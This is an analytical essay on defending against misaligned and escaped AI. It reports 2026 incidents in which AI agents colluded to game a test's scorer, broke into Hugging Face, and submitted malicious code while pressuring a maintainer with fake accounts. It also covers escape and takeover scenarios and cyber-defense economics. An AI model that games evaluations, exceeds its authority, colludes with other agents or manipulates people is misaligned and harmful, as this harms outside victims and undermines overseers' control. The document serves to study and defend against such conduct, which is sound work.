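Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had run the attack from start to finish, and that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. The agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement.

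Hugging Face learned the source of the break-in nine days after it began. By then, Hugging Face had ended the attack, two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the attacker and victim were American and the defensive tool was Chinese. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, criminals can keep using it, but so can defenders in an emergency.

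OpenAI had some warning on June 27, when an alert led its staff to unusual activity by agents in the same type of test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to inquire as a possible victim.

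At OpenAI's request, the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior from July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the findings for Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test. Of these, 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini reports that the agents could already produce the test's answers without solving the tasks as intended, and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

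Afterwards, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model and tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow its research. It gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. Its longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and incident handling, including closer checks on the models' written reasoning and the tools they use.

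Hugging Face could end the attack on its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. On July 19, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, the agents were still gaining access inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. If a secretive laboratory abroad had developed the agents, Hugging Face could still have repaired its systems, but it might never have learned the cause, and the agents could have moved on to a less prepared target.

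### The British incident and its replays

A second incident that month occurred while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing American models. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, over 122 runs in total. It deliberately allowed them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

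In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused but, like Hugging Face, could not stop the agent itself. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its machines, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm but wrote that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

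In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to test whether better information would have stopped the model. On long tasks, a model regularly summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools so that it could not harm anyone.

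When the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, with about four additions, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and go beyond its task. But it continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where their answers described the attack as harmful. A country facing a system like this could not count on stopping it by explaining that its targets are real.

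The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or less. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning.

When Mythos 5 did not attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as failing to set up an email account. This is encouraging for defenders in the short run, since ordinary barriers can stop a model with few scruples. But a more capable model will get past more of these barriers. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than the older Opus 4.8.

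Newer Anthropic models attacked rarely or never. They also recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a real attack.

### How far these cases resemble an escape

Neither incident was a lasting escape. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI or AISI controlled, and each organisation could shut them down once it noticed the problem. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about a system that has spread to other people's computers, pays for its own electricity and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down.

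The agents also had the narrow aim of passing a test. A system that wanted to survive or gain power might avoid easily detected attacks and wait for a better opportunity. The test conditions also made bad behaviour more likely. In a later OpenAI evaluation, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. AISI also warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions.

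Both organisations also cooperated with the people affected. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. A military laboratory might deny everything or refuse to shut down its most valuable system on the word of a rival.

The incidents are evidence that current models can break into a real company's systems without human direction, and that a developer can fail to notice for days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe activity of its kind the company has found from its models. One of the outside investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

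Smaller incidents have continued. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from another organisation's tests probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff but did not reach private data.

### Could well-aligned AI at home hold it off?

Much defensive planning relies on the hope that a country's own AI systems could do whatever a misaligned one can. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano assumes more generally that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain it about as much influence. He means flexible influence, which is resources and power that their owner can later use for many purposes. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes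 rule out an opponent's advantage by adopting the opponent's strategy.

In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He builds on a symmetry argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, and every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then the AI has no advantage and each of the 100 players should expect to end up with an equal share. Together, the human groups would keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

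The argument does not require the human groups to cooperate, so it appeals to a country that has to defend itself alone. But it assumes that each group has AI as capable and as willing to help as the unaligned system, and that influence is a fixed total, so whatever one player loses, another gains.

Even if these conditions hold, the argument addresses only a group's share of influence, not the damage it suffers along the way. A country could keep its share of the world's resources after an attack that killed a million of its people, but its defense would still have failed to reach the risk.

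However careful a country is, its safety from an escaped AI system also depends on how well other countries protect their computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful country has 20% of the world's computing power, the escaped system has 1%, and other countries have the remaining 79%. The careful country has twenty times as much computing power as the system. If the other countries defend themselves badly and the system seizes half of their computing power, it will have about 40% of the world's total, twice as much as the careful country, even though nothing has changed inside the careful country's borders.

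### Where copying the strategy breaks down

Christiano wrote the essay largely to examine how the assumption could fail. The first problem he lists is alignment. If people do not know how to make AI systems pursue the intended goals, they may own 99% of the computers but be unable to use them well. The escaped system does not have this problem in the same form, because it is already pursuing its own goals.

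The July incidents make this a practical concern. A country that wants the best available hacking skills for its defense might use GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5, both of which took unsanctioned actions that month. A defensive agent given a very difficult task, such as removing an intruder from a power company's network in one night, might also start ignoring its limits. Its owners can supervise it closely, but each wait for human approval gives the intruder more time.

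Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, raised a related objection in the comments on the essay. An AI system that respects its users' wishes may also act on their mistakes, which an unaligned rival can exploit. People may also be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano replied that users need not understand every step, because they can ask for something broad, such as flexible influence that remains under their control, and a well-aligned system can work out which resources will provide it. His answer seems adequate if such a system exists, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee one.

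Threats against humans are another weakness on his list. An escaped system might threaten to shut off a country's water unless the government leaves it alone. The government may have nothing comparable to threaten in return, since a system with many copies loses little when somebody deletes one. The defender may give up resources in response to a threat that is never carried out, even though its networks remain intact. If the threat is carried out, both sides may lose, which contradicts the argument's assumption of a fixed total.

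Human fragility makes such threats worse. People need food, clean air and medicine, whereas an AI system needs chips and electricity. A pandemic could kill much of a country's population and leave its data centres undamaged, at least until they needed repairs. No human group can copy a strategy that relies on this difference. The vaccine stockpiles and detection networks described earlier can make people less vulnerable, but they have to work against a pathogen that may have been designed to defeat them.

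Human groups also coordinate poorly. The symmetry argument can still hold if each group does well on its own, but poor coordination becomes a serious weakness if misaligned systems can combine their efforts more easily than people can. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found one another and shared what they learned. The two companies did not connect their findings until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

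Christiano worried that people might give their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. For example, a foreign company might keep an escaped system running because it is profitable. A careful country could warn against this but could not forbid it.

Wei Dai thought that if the assumption proves false, or too hard to make true, other goals would deserve more effort, such as getting far enough ahead to prevent unaligned systems from arising, or coordinating the world's governments. Rivals might use sabotage or war to stop a party from seeking that kind of dominance, while coordination would mean giving up the attempt to defend alone.

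### More resources and an earlier start

Defense can still work despite these failures, because defenders usually have time to prepare. Before any AI escapes, they can spend months using AI agents to attack their own networks, fix the vulnerabilities the agents find, and repeat the tests with each new model. OpenAI recommends that organisations do this continuously, since small changes to a network often create new vulnerabilities.

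An escaped system would start with far fewer resources than those defending against it. It would need computers able to run it, which are expensive for a large model. It would have to steal them, or rent them with money it had earned or stolen, and every theft or payment might expose it. Training a successor to improve itself would take far more computing power, which is difficult to use unnoticed. Meanwhile, the defenders could train better models openly.

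Defenders can also share the work of responding once someone identifies a danger. If one company works out how an intruder behaves, others can search their networks for the same signs. The two July incidents offer some support for this optimistic view. Within days, Hugging Face ended an attack by hundreds of agents, and a single volunteer maintainer turned away one of the world's strongest models.

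The quality of the two sides' AI might matter more than the quantity. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. An escape is perhaps most likely to happen this way, while a leading laboratory is developing its newest system. A country without such a laboratory would then have to defend itself with older models. More computing power could make up for a small gap in ability, but probably not for one so large that the defenders' systems could not recognise the attack.

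A country with a hundred times the resources of an escaped AI system can use them against it only after noticing that something is wrong. If the system does most of its damage in a week and the defenders take ten days to notice, those resources can't prevent most of the damage. Backups and manual procedures are useful because they work even when nobody has detected anything.

### How more investment changes the balance

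AI may not consistently favour either attack or defense. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) presents simple models of invasions and cyberattacks in which growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

If both armies in an invasion are small, the defender cannot guard the whole border. As both grow, the attacker can at first send more troops through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the border, further growth on both sides makes it harder to break through.

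A made-up example shows how the same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance p of finding any particular one. Their searches are independent, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is, on average:

100 × p × (1 − p)

If both sides find 10% of the flaws, the attacker has nine it can use. If both find 50%, the attacker has 25, so better tools for everyone have made the program less safe. At 90% the number falls back to nine, and at 99% to about one. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and at 99% the chance that at least one remains available is still 63%. Both sides would have to find 99.9% of the flaws to bring that chance down to about 10%.

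Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this pattern may help predict the effects of AI when AI mainly increases the amount of something people already do. Using cheap AI agents to search for flaws resembles a large increase in investment by both attackers and defenders. Attackers could then do better than before for a period, but defense could win in the long run. An AI system's escape during that period would be much more dangerous than one after it.

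Organisations also sit at different points on this curve. A bank that repairs its software every day may have reached the part that favours defenders, while a hospital with old equipment is still near the dangerous middle. A country can move its own hospitals along the curve by spending more, without anyone else's agreement. In some areas, the curve may never favour defenders. People cannot repair the human body as quickly as they can update a program, so more investment in designing pathogens and countermeasures may not put the defender ahead.

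### What evidence would favour each side

The defenders' case would be stronger if each newer model searched the same well-maintained software and found fewer serious flaws than the last. It would also be stronger if organisations with older AI systems repeatedly stopped newer models in realistic exercises, without knowing beforehand when or how the attack would come. Hugging Face is one real example, but it stopped the agents only after they had reached internal data.

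Trustworthy defensive AI would matter just as much. Järviniemi and colleagues were able to measure how often a model misbehaved, but some of the models that behaved well recognised that they were being tested. Low rates of misconduct among models that show no sign of recognising a test would be better evidence of trustworthiness, especially on long and nearly impossible tasks. So would a record of defensive agents reporting failure when they could not succeed within their limits.

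The risk would look more serious if a model ran for weeks on computers outside its developer's control, or paid for new ones without being noticed. It would also look more serious if the gap grew between laboratories' internal models and those available to defenders. Repeated discoveries of old incidents, like the one that Anthropic found after seven months, would suggest that some current incidents are also going unnoticed.

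Detection time may be the most useful figure to track, provided that investigators count from the first intrusion and include cases discovered by accident. If victims usually notice intrusions within hours and AI developers can identify the source the same day, defenders will have a chance to use their greater resources. In July 2026, OpenAI took twelve days after its agents first accessed the internet to link them to the attack, and the decisive clues included credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

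## Attacks on infrastructure that many countries share

The victims of the July 2026 incidents owned the systems they were defending, but much of what a country relies on belongs to others. Its banks run code written by volunteers abroad, and their payments cross cables owned by foreign companies. An attacker who damages one of these shared systems can harm every country that uses it, however well each has secured its own computers.

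| Shared system | Who controls it | What one country can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse | Volunteers and companies that maintain each project | Inspect the code and repair its own copies |
| Internet routing, which directs traffic between networks | Tens of thousands of networks, each announcing its own routes | Check the routes that its own networks accept |
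| Internet naming, which turns names into numerical addresses | ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinates the top level; many organisations run the rest | Run its own national domain and keep local copies of records |
| Undersea cables | Telecom companies and technology companies such as Google and Meta | Guard the landing points and pay for spare routes |
| Cloud services | Mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Keep backups elsewhere |
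| Cryptographic standards | Standards bodies, above all the American agency NIST | Choose different standards for its own systems |
| Payment networks | Card companies such as Visa, and Swift, a Belgian cooperative that banks own | Build a domestic network |

### How an attack elsewhere reaches a careful party

Suppose a bank installs every security update on the day it appears. One of its programs contains a small open-source component for compressing files, which a volunteer in another country maintains. An attacker tricks the volunteer into accepting a change that contains hidden code. The bank's operating system supplier includes the new version in an update, and the bank's staff install it that evening. The firewall lets the update through because it comes from a trusted supplier, and the hidden code then gives the attacker access to the bank. A bank that updates only twice a year might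 have avoided the compromised version.

This nearly happened in 2024 with XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan then added a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. Most suppliers had not yet put the new version into general release. In the British incident, Mythos 5 also combined malicious code with fake accounts, but within a test run rather than over two years.

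An attack on routing can work without touching the victim's computers. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can deliver to, and routers use the announcement that covers the narrowest range. In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered local internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did this by announcing a false route for some of YouTube's addresses, and its carrier in Hong Kong passed the announcement on to other networks. For about two hours, much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and was lost.

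That was an accident, but an attacker could redirect a bank's traffic in the same way. The bank can sign a record of which network may announce its addresses. However, the signature helps only if other networks check it, so the bank's safety depends partly on carriers it has never dealt with.

### The interdependent security model

A party may have less reason to protect itself if its neighbors are careless. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, explain this with two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening catches any bomb in the bags an airline checks in, but bags transferred from the other airline go onto its planes without inspection. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

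The model has four quantities:

- c is the cost of protection.
- L is the size of a loss.
- p is the probability that an unprotected party suffers a loss that starts on its own property. Protection lowers this to zero.
- q is the probability that an unprotected neighbor passes on a loss. The party's own protection does nothing about this.

The model also assumes that a second loss adds nothing to the first, since a bomb can destroy a plane only once. Each party's expected cost is then:

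| | Neighbor protects | Neighbor does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Party protects | c | c + qL |
| Party does not protect | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor (1 − p) appears because a loss from the neighbor matters only if the party has not already suffered one of its own.

If the neighbor protects itself, the party gains from doing the same whenever c is below pL. If the neighbor does not, the party gains only when c + qL is less than pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to:

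c < p(1 − q)L

Protection prevents the party's own loss, but this helps only if the neighbor does not cause the same loss anyway. The probability that the neighbor does not cause it is 1 − q.

When c is below p(1 − q)L, a party is better off protecting itself whatever its neighbor does. When c is above pL, it is always better off unprotected. Between these values there are two stable outcomes, one where both parties protect themselves and one where neither does. Both are stable because neither party can gain by changing its choice alone.

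For example, let p = 0.2, q = 0.5, L = 1,000 and c = 150. The lower threshold is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100 and the upper threshold is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the cost of protection, 150, falls between them.

| | Neighbor protects | Neighbor does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Party protects | 150 | 650 |
| Party does not protect | 200 | 600 |

If its neighbor is protected, a party can pay 150 for protection and avoid an expected loss of 200. If the neighbor is unprotected, the party still pays 150 for protection but keeps a residual risk of 500 that it cannot reduce on its own. The total is 650, compared with 600 for doing nothing. Two unprotected parties bear 600 each, although they would bear only 150 each if both protected themselves. Neither wants to go first, because it would lose 50 unless the other followed.

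If protection cost 300 instead, trust would not be enough, and the parties would need an enforceable rule. Both would still be better off protected, paying 300 each instead of 600. But each would be tempted to drop its own protection while its neighbor stayed protected, because it would then pay only 200.

A government can change these incentives by fining unprotected parties, but only those within its jurisdiction. If protection costs the original 150, a fine of just over 50 would make it worthwhile even beside a careless neighbor. Courts could also make careless parties pay for the losses they pass on, although Kunreuther and Heal note that tracing the cause of a loss can be slow and expensive. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, adds that cross-border claims bring uncertainty about which court should hear them and which country's law applies.

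### How networks make the problem worse

An airline passes a dangerous bag to only one other airline, but an infected computer can infect every other computer on its network. In this version of the model, q cannot be larger than p, because a computer has to catch a virus before it can pass it on. If n computers share the network and none of the others has protection, the expected loss that they inflict on a protected one is:

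[1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)] × L

Protecting one computer then pays only if its cost, c, is below p(1 − q)^(n−1) × L. With p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000, this threshold is 180 for two computers, 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. With the same numbers, the threshold for ten airlines would still be about 181. On a very large network of unprotected computers, almost no protection is worth its cost to an owner who buys it alone.

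The NotPetya attack of 2017 began with an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Inside a company's network, the malware could steal passwords from one vulnerable computer and use them to enter others that were fully patched. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which was probably not the intended target, lost up to $300 million.

The model treats q as fixed, but a company can often lower it. If a company divides its network so that an infected partner can reach only a small part of it, q might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in the two-party example. The loss the company cannot prevent on its own would then fall from 500 to 100. The lower threshold would rise from 100 to 180, so protection at a cost of 150 would be worth buying even if the partner were careless. Dividing the network works well against infections from a partner's network. It helps less against hidden code in a trusted update, and not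 at all when traffic is misrouted between two carriers abroad.

### How a few parties can bring in the rest

When there are two stable outcomes, a few parties can sometimes move everyone from the worse one to the better one, which economists call tipping. Each party that protects itself removes a source of danger for the others, so those others gain more from protecting themselves.

If protection costs 150 in the same network of ten computers, each with a different owner, an owner gains from it as long as no more than two of the other nine computers are unprotected. With two unprotected, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.9² × 1,000 = 162, but with three it falls to 146, just below the cost. The remaining owners will therefore follow out of self-interest if seven agree to invest, but not if only six do.

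Fewer parties may be enough if some of them pass on most of the danger. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows how to find the smallest group whose precautions would lead the rest to follow, and proves that it is also the cheapest. For internet routing, this group would probably be the largest carriers. Several of them already reject announcements that contradict a signed record, which gives smaller networks a reason to sign theirs. Members of a group can also refuse to deal with outsiders who remain careless. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could stop accepting bags from any airline that does not screen them.

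Tipping happens only if the remaining parties choose to protect themselves once their neighbors have done so. A poor country may not be able to afford protection, whatever the level of risk. A government that spies through insecure foreign networks may prefer them to stay insecure.

### One repair for everyone

Shared software also helps defenders, because one party that finds and fixes a flaw protects everyone who installs the fix. This is best-shot protection. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in England, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address before it spread. He registered the address, and most copies of the worm stopped spreading.

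AI could make help with finding software flaws much more common. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic offers free scans to open-source projects, and since April 2026 it has also given selected defenders access to its strongest models through Project Glasswing.

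The standard public catalogue of known flaws gained 93,450 entries in 2026 up to November 9, according to the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It gained roughly 48,000 in all of 2025.

Repairs have not kept up. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the entries as of November 2:

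| Status | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed publicly | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the listed flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Since early September, the total had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15.

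The ledger probably makes progress look slower than it is. VulnCheck counted 442 catalogue entries that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and projects usually publish an entry when a repair is ready. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 flaws. Attackers may have had little use for the others, or the owners may have repaired them in time.

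People are the main bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. It now sends some unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

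AI may help write the repairs, but they need careful checking. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under varied conditions (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models rarely closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Newer models may do better, but a difficult repair will still need someone who knows the software well.

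The shortage of repairs affects the balance between attack and defense. The earlier example of a program with 100 flaws assumed that the defender repairs everything it finds. If it repairs only a fraction f of its findings, the average number of flaws left for the attacker is:

100 × p × (1 − f × p)

If both sides find 90% of the flaws and defenders repair half of those they find (f = 1/2), about 50 remain usable instead of nine. At that rate of repair, the number of usable flaws keeps rising as both sides improve their searches, so the later phase that favors defenders never arrives. Better tools help defenders in the end only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find.

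### Where a shared repair stops helping

A patch protects only the organisations that install it. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that the worm used, yet the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to research by the credit-rating company Moody's, organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers exploit.

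Publishing a fix can make slow organisations less safe at first, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. If this takes an attacker three days, a hospital that installs the fix after 90 days is exposed for 87 days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, the hospital's exposure rises only to 89 days, but a company that updates on the second day goes from being safe to being exposed for a day. A country can reduce this exposure at home by paying for staff and requiring prompt updates.

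Old equipment is harder to protect. A hospital scanner may last 15 years but receive updates from its manufacturer for only ten. The hospital can disconnect the scanner or put it behind a separate barrier, but someone still has to move the images to the doctors' computers. Replacing the scanner could cost more than a million dollars.

Outsiders can find a flaw in a closed system but usually cannot repair it, because only the manufacturer has the source code and the right to change it. If the manufacturer is abroad, a government may have to choose between waiting for a fix and banning a product that its own power stations need.

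In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they called for collective action to protect hospitals, water plants and similar services. Several signatories sell AI or security products, but the slow pace of repairs supports their concern.

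### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Most software flaws come from a programmer's mistake and can be fixed by changing a few lines of code. But a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses it, even those with perfect code. The programs' owners have to switch to a different method, which can take years.

AI systems have started to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

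Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings on December 5. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

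Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had urged an immediate move to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their systems by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

The NSA also wanted to slow the research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused this work at the agency's request. Anthropic had reportedly stopped in October and Google in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement announced no pause. According to Reuters, the agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work in this field and a right to see important findings first.

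There is a reasonable case for a pause. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, and the attack would be useful until the world changes its encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly accepted that the government should decide who sees such findings and when.

Critics doubt that one country can contain them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would continue the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports delaying the release of dangerous details but opposes slowing the search for them. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put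 Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

Goldwasser seems right to separate secrecy from a pause. A laboratory can keep a method secret, warn the people who need to act, and keep looking for other weaknesses. A pause makes more sense if the laboratory cannot protect its results from theft, or if rivals would not find the same results on their own for years. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, which suggests another capable laboratory could too.

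The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, said this was the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes because the world was already replacing its older public-key methods. Designers can still reject a weak replacement before billions of devices depend on it.

A country can change the encryption between its own offices without anyone else's agreement, but traffic with the outside world requires both ends to support the new method. An upgraded bank that receives a connection from an old foreign system must either refuse it or fall back on the weaker encryption. A few large companies could lead many others to upgrade, and Reuters reports that Google and Mozilla, which make web browsers, have accelerated their own plans. Upgrading will not protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded in a form that it can later break.

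### Separate national systems

A country can instead try to rely less on shared infrastructure. A 2019 Russian law aims to keep the domestic internet running if its links to the outside world fail. Russia also processes domestic card payments on its own network, which it built after Western sanctions in 2014. When Visa and Mastercard suspended operations there in March 2022, their Russian-issued cards kept working in Russian shops but stopped working abroad.

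A separate network protects well against an outage or a foreign company's decision to withdraw, but less well against an attacker. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges on a network with no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. Separate networks also usually run the same Linux, open-source components and foreign chips as other networks.

Separate cryptographic standards can share a weakness too. SM2, China's main national standard for public-key encryption, is based on elliptic curves, as are many Western standards. A general method for breaking elliptic-curve encryption would probably threaten both.

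South Korea's experience shows the harm a national standard can do. The country developed its own cipher, SEED, in the late 1990s, when American export controls limited the encryption in foreign browsers. Banks delivered it as an add-on for Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and many customers needed that browser for more than a decade. North Korean hackers later exploited flaws in security programs that Korean websites required their users to install. Fewer people examine a small national system for flaws, and one successful attack can affect almost everyone in the country.

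The two-party model gives a rough way to compare the costs and benefits of separation. A protected party with a careless neighbor had an expected cost of 650, including 500 that its own defenses could not reach. Suppose separation costs another 250. If it lowers q from 0.5 to 0.1, the total falls to 150 + 250 + 100 = 500, and separation is worthwhile. If the two sides still share so much software that q falls only to 0.3, the total rises to 700, which is worse than staying connected. The model does not count the trade and scientific cooperation that a country might also lose.

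A cheaper option is for a country to stay connected but prepare to operate alone for a few weeks. Its government can keep copies of domain name records and important open-source code inside the country, practise disconnecting, and require banks to maintain a domestic route for card payments. These measures would limit the damage from a cut cable or a failed foreign cloud service, but they would not protect against a backdoor already in the stored code.

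## The pressure to race

In the cases so far, the danger to a country came from what outsiders did, but in a race its own response to them is part of the danger. A government that fears a rival may speed up its AI programme, which gives the rival a reason to speed up too. In the formula for residual risk, the chance that a disaster starts elsewhere then depends partly on the government's choices, and the disaster may also start at home.

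### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this trap the security dilemma. Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, and every state may end up worse off even though none of them wanted a conflict.

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If defense is easier and looks different from attack, states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the two look alike.

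AI often fails the second test. A model that finds flaws in a country's own hospital software can find the same flaws in hospitals abroad, and a data centre that trains medical models looks much like one that trains military models. Unlike most hurried weapons programmes, which mainly threaten the enemy, a hurried AI project may also produce a system that its own builders cannot control.

### A model of a race

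Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

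Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the follower could then overtake it by taking fewer precautions. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ to win. It compares two expected values:

- overtaking the leader: s − Δ
- letting the leader win: s(1 − e)

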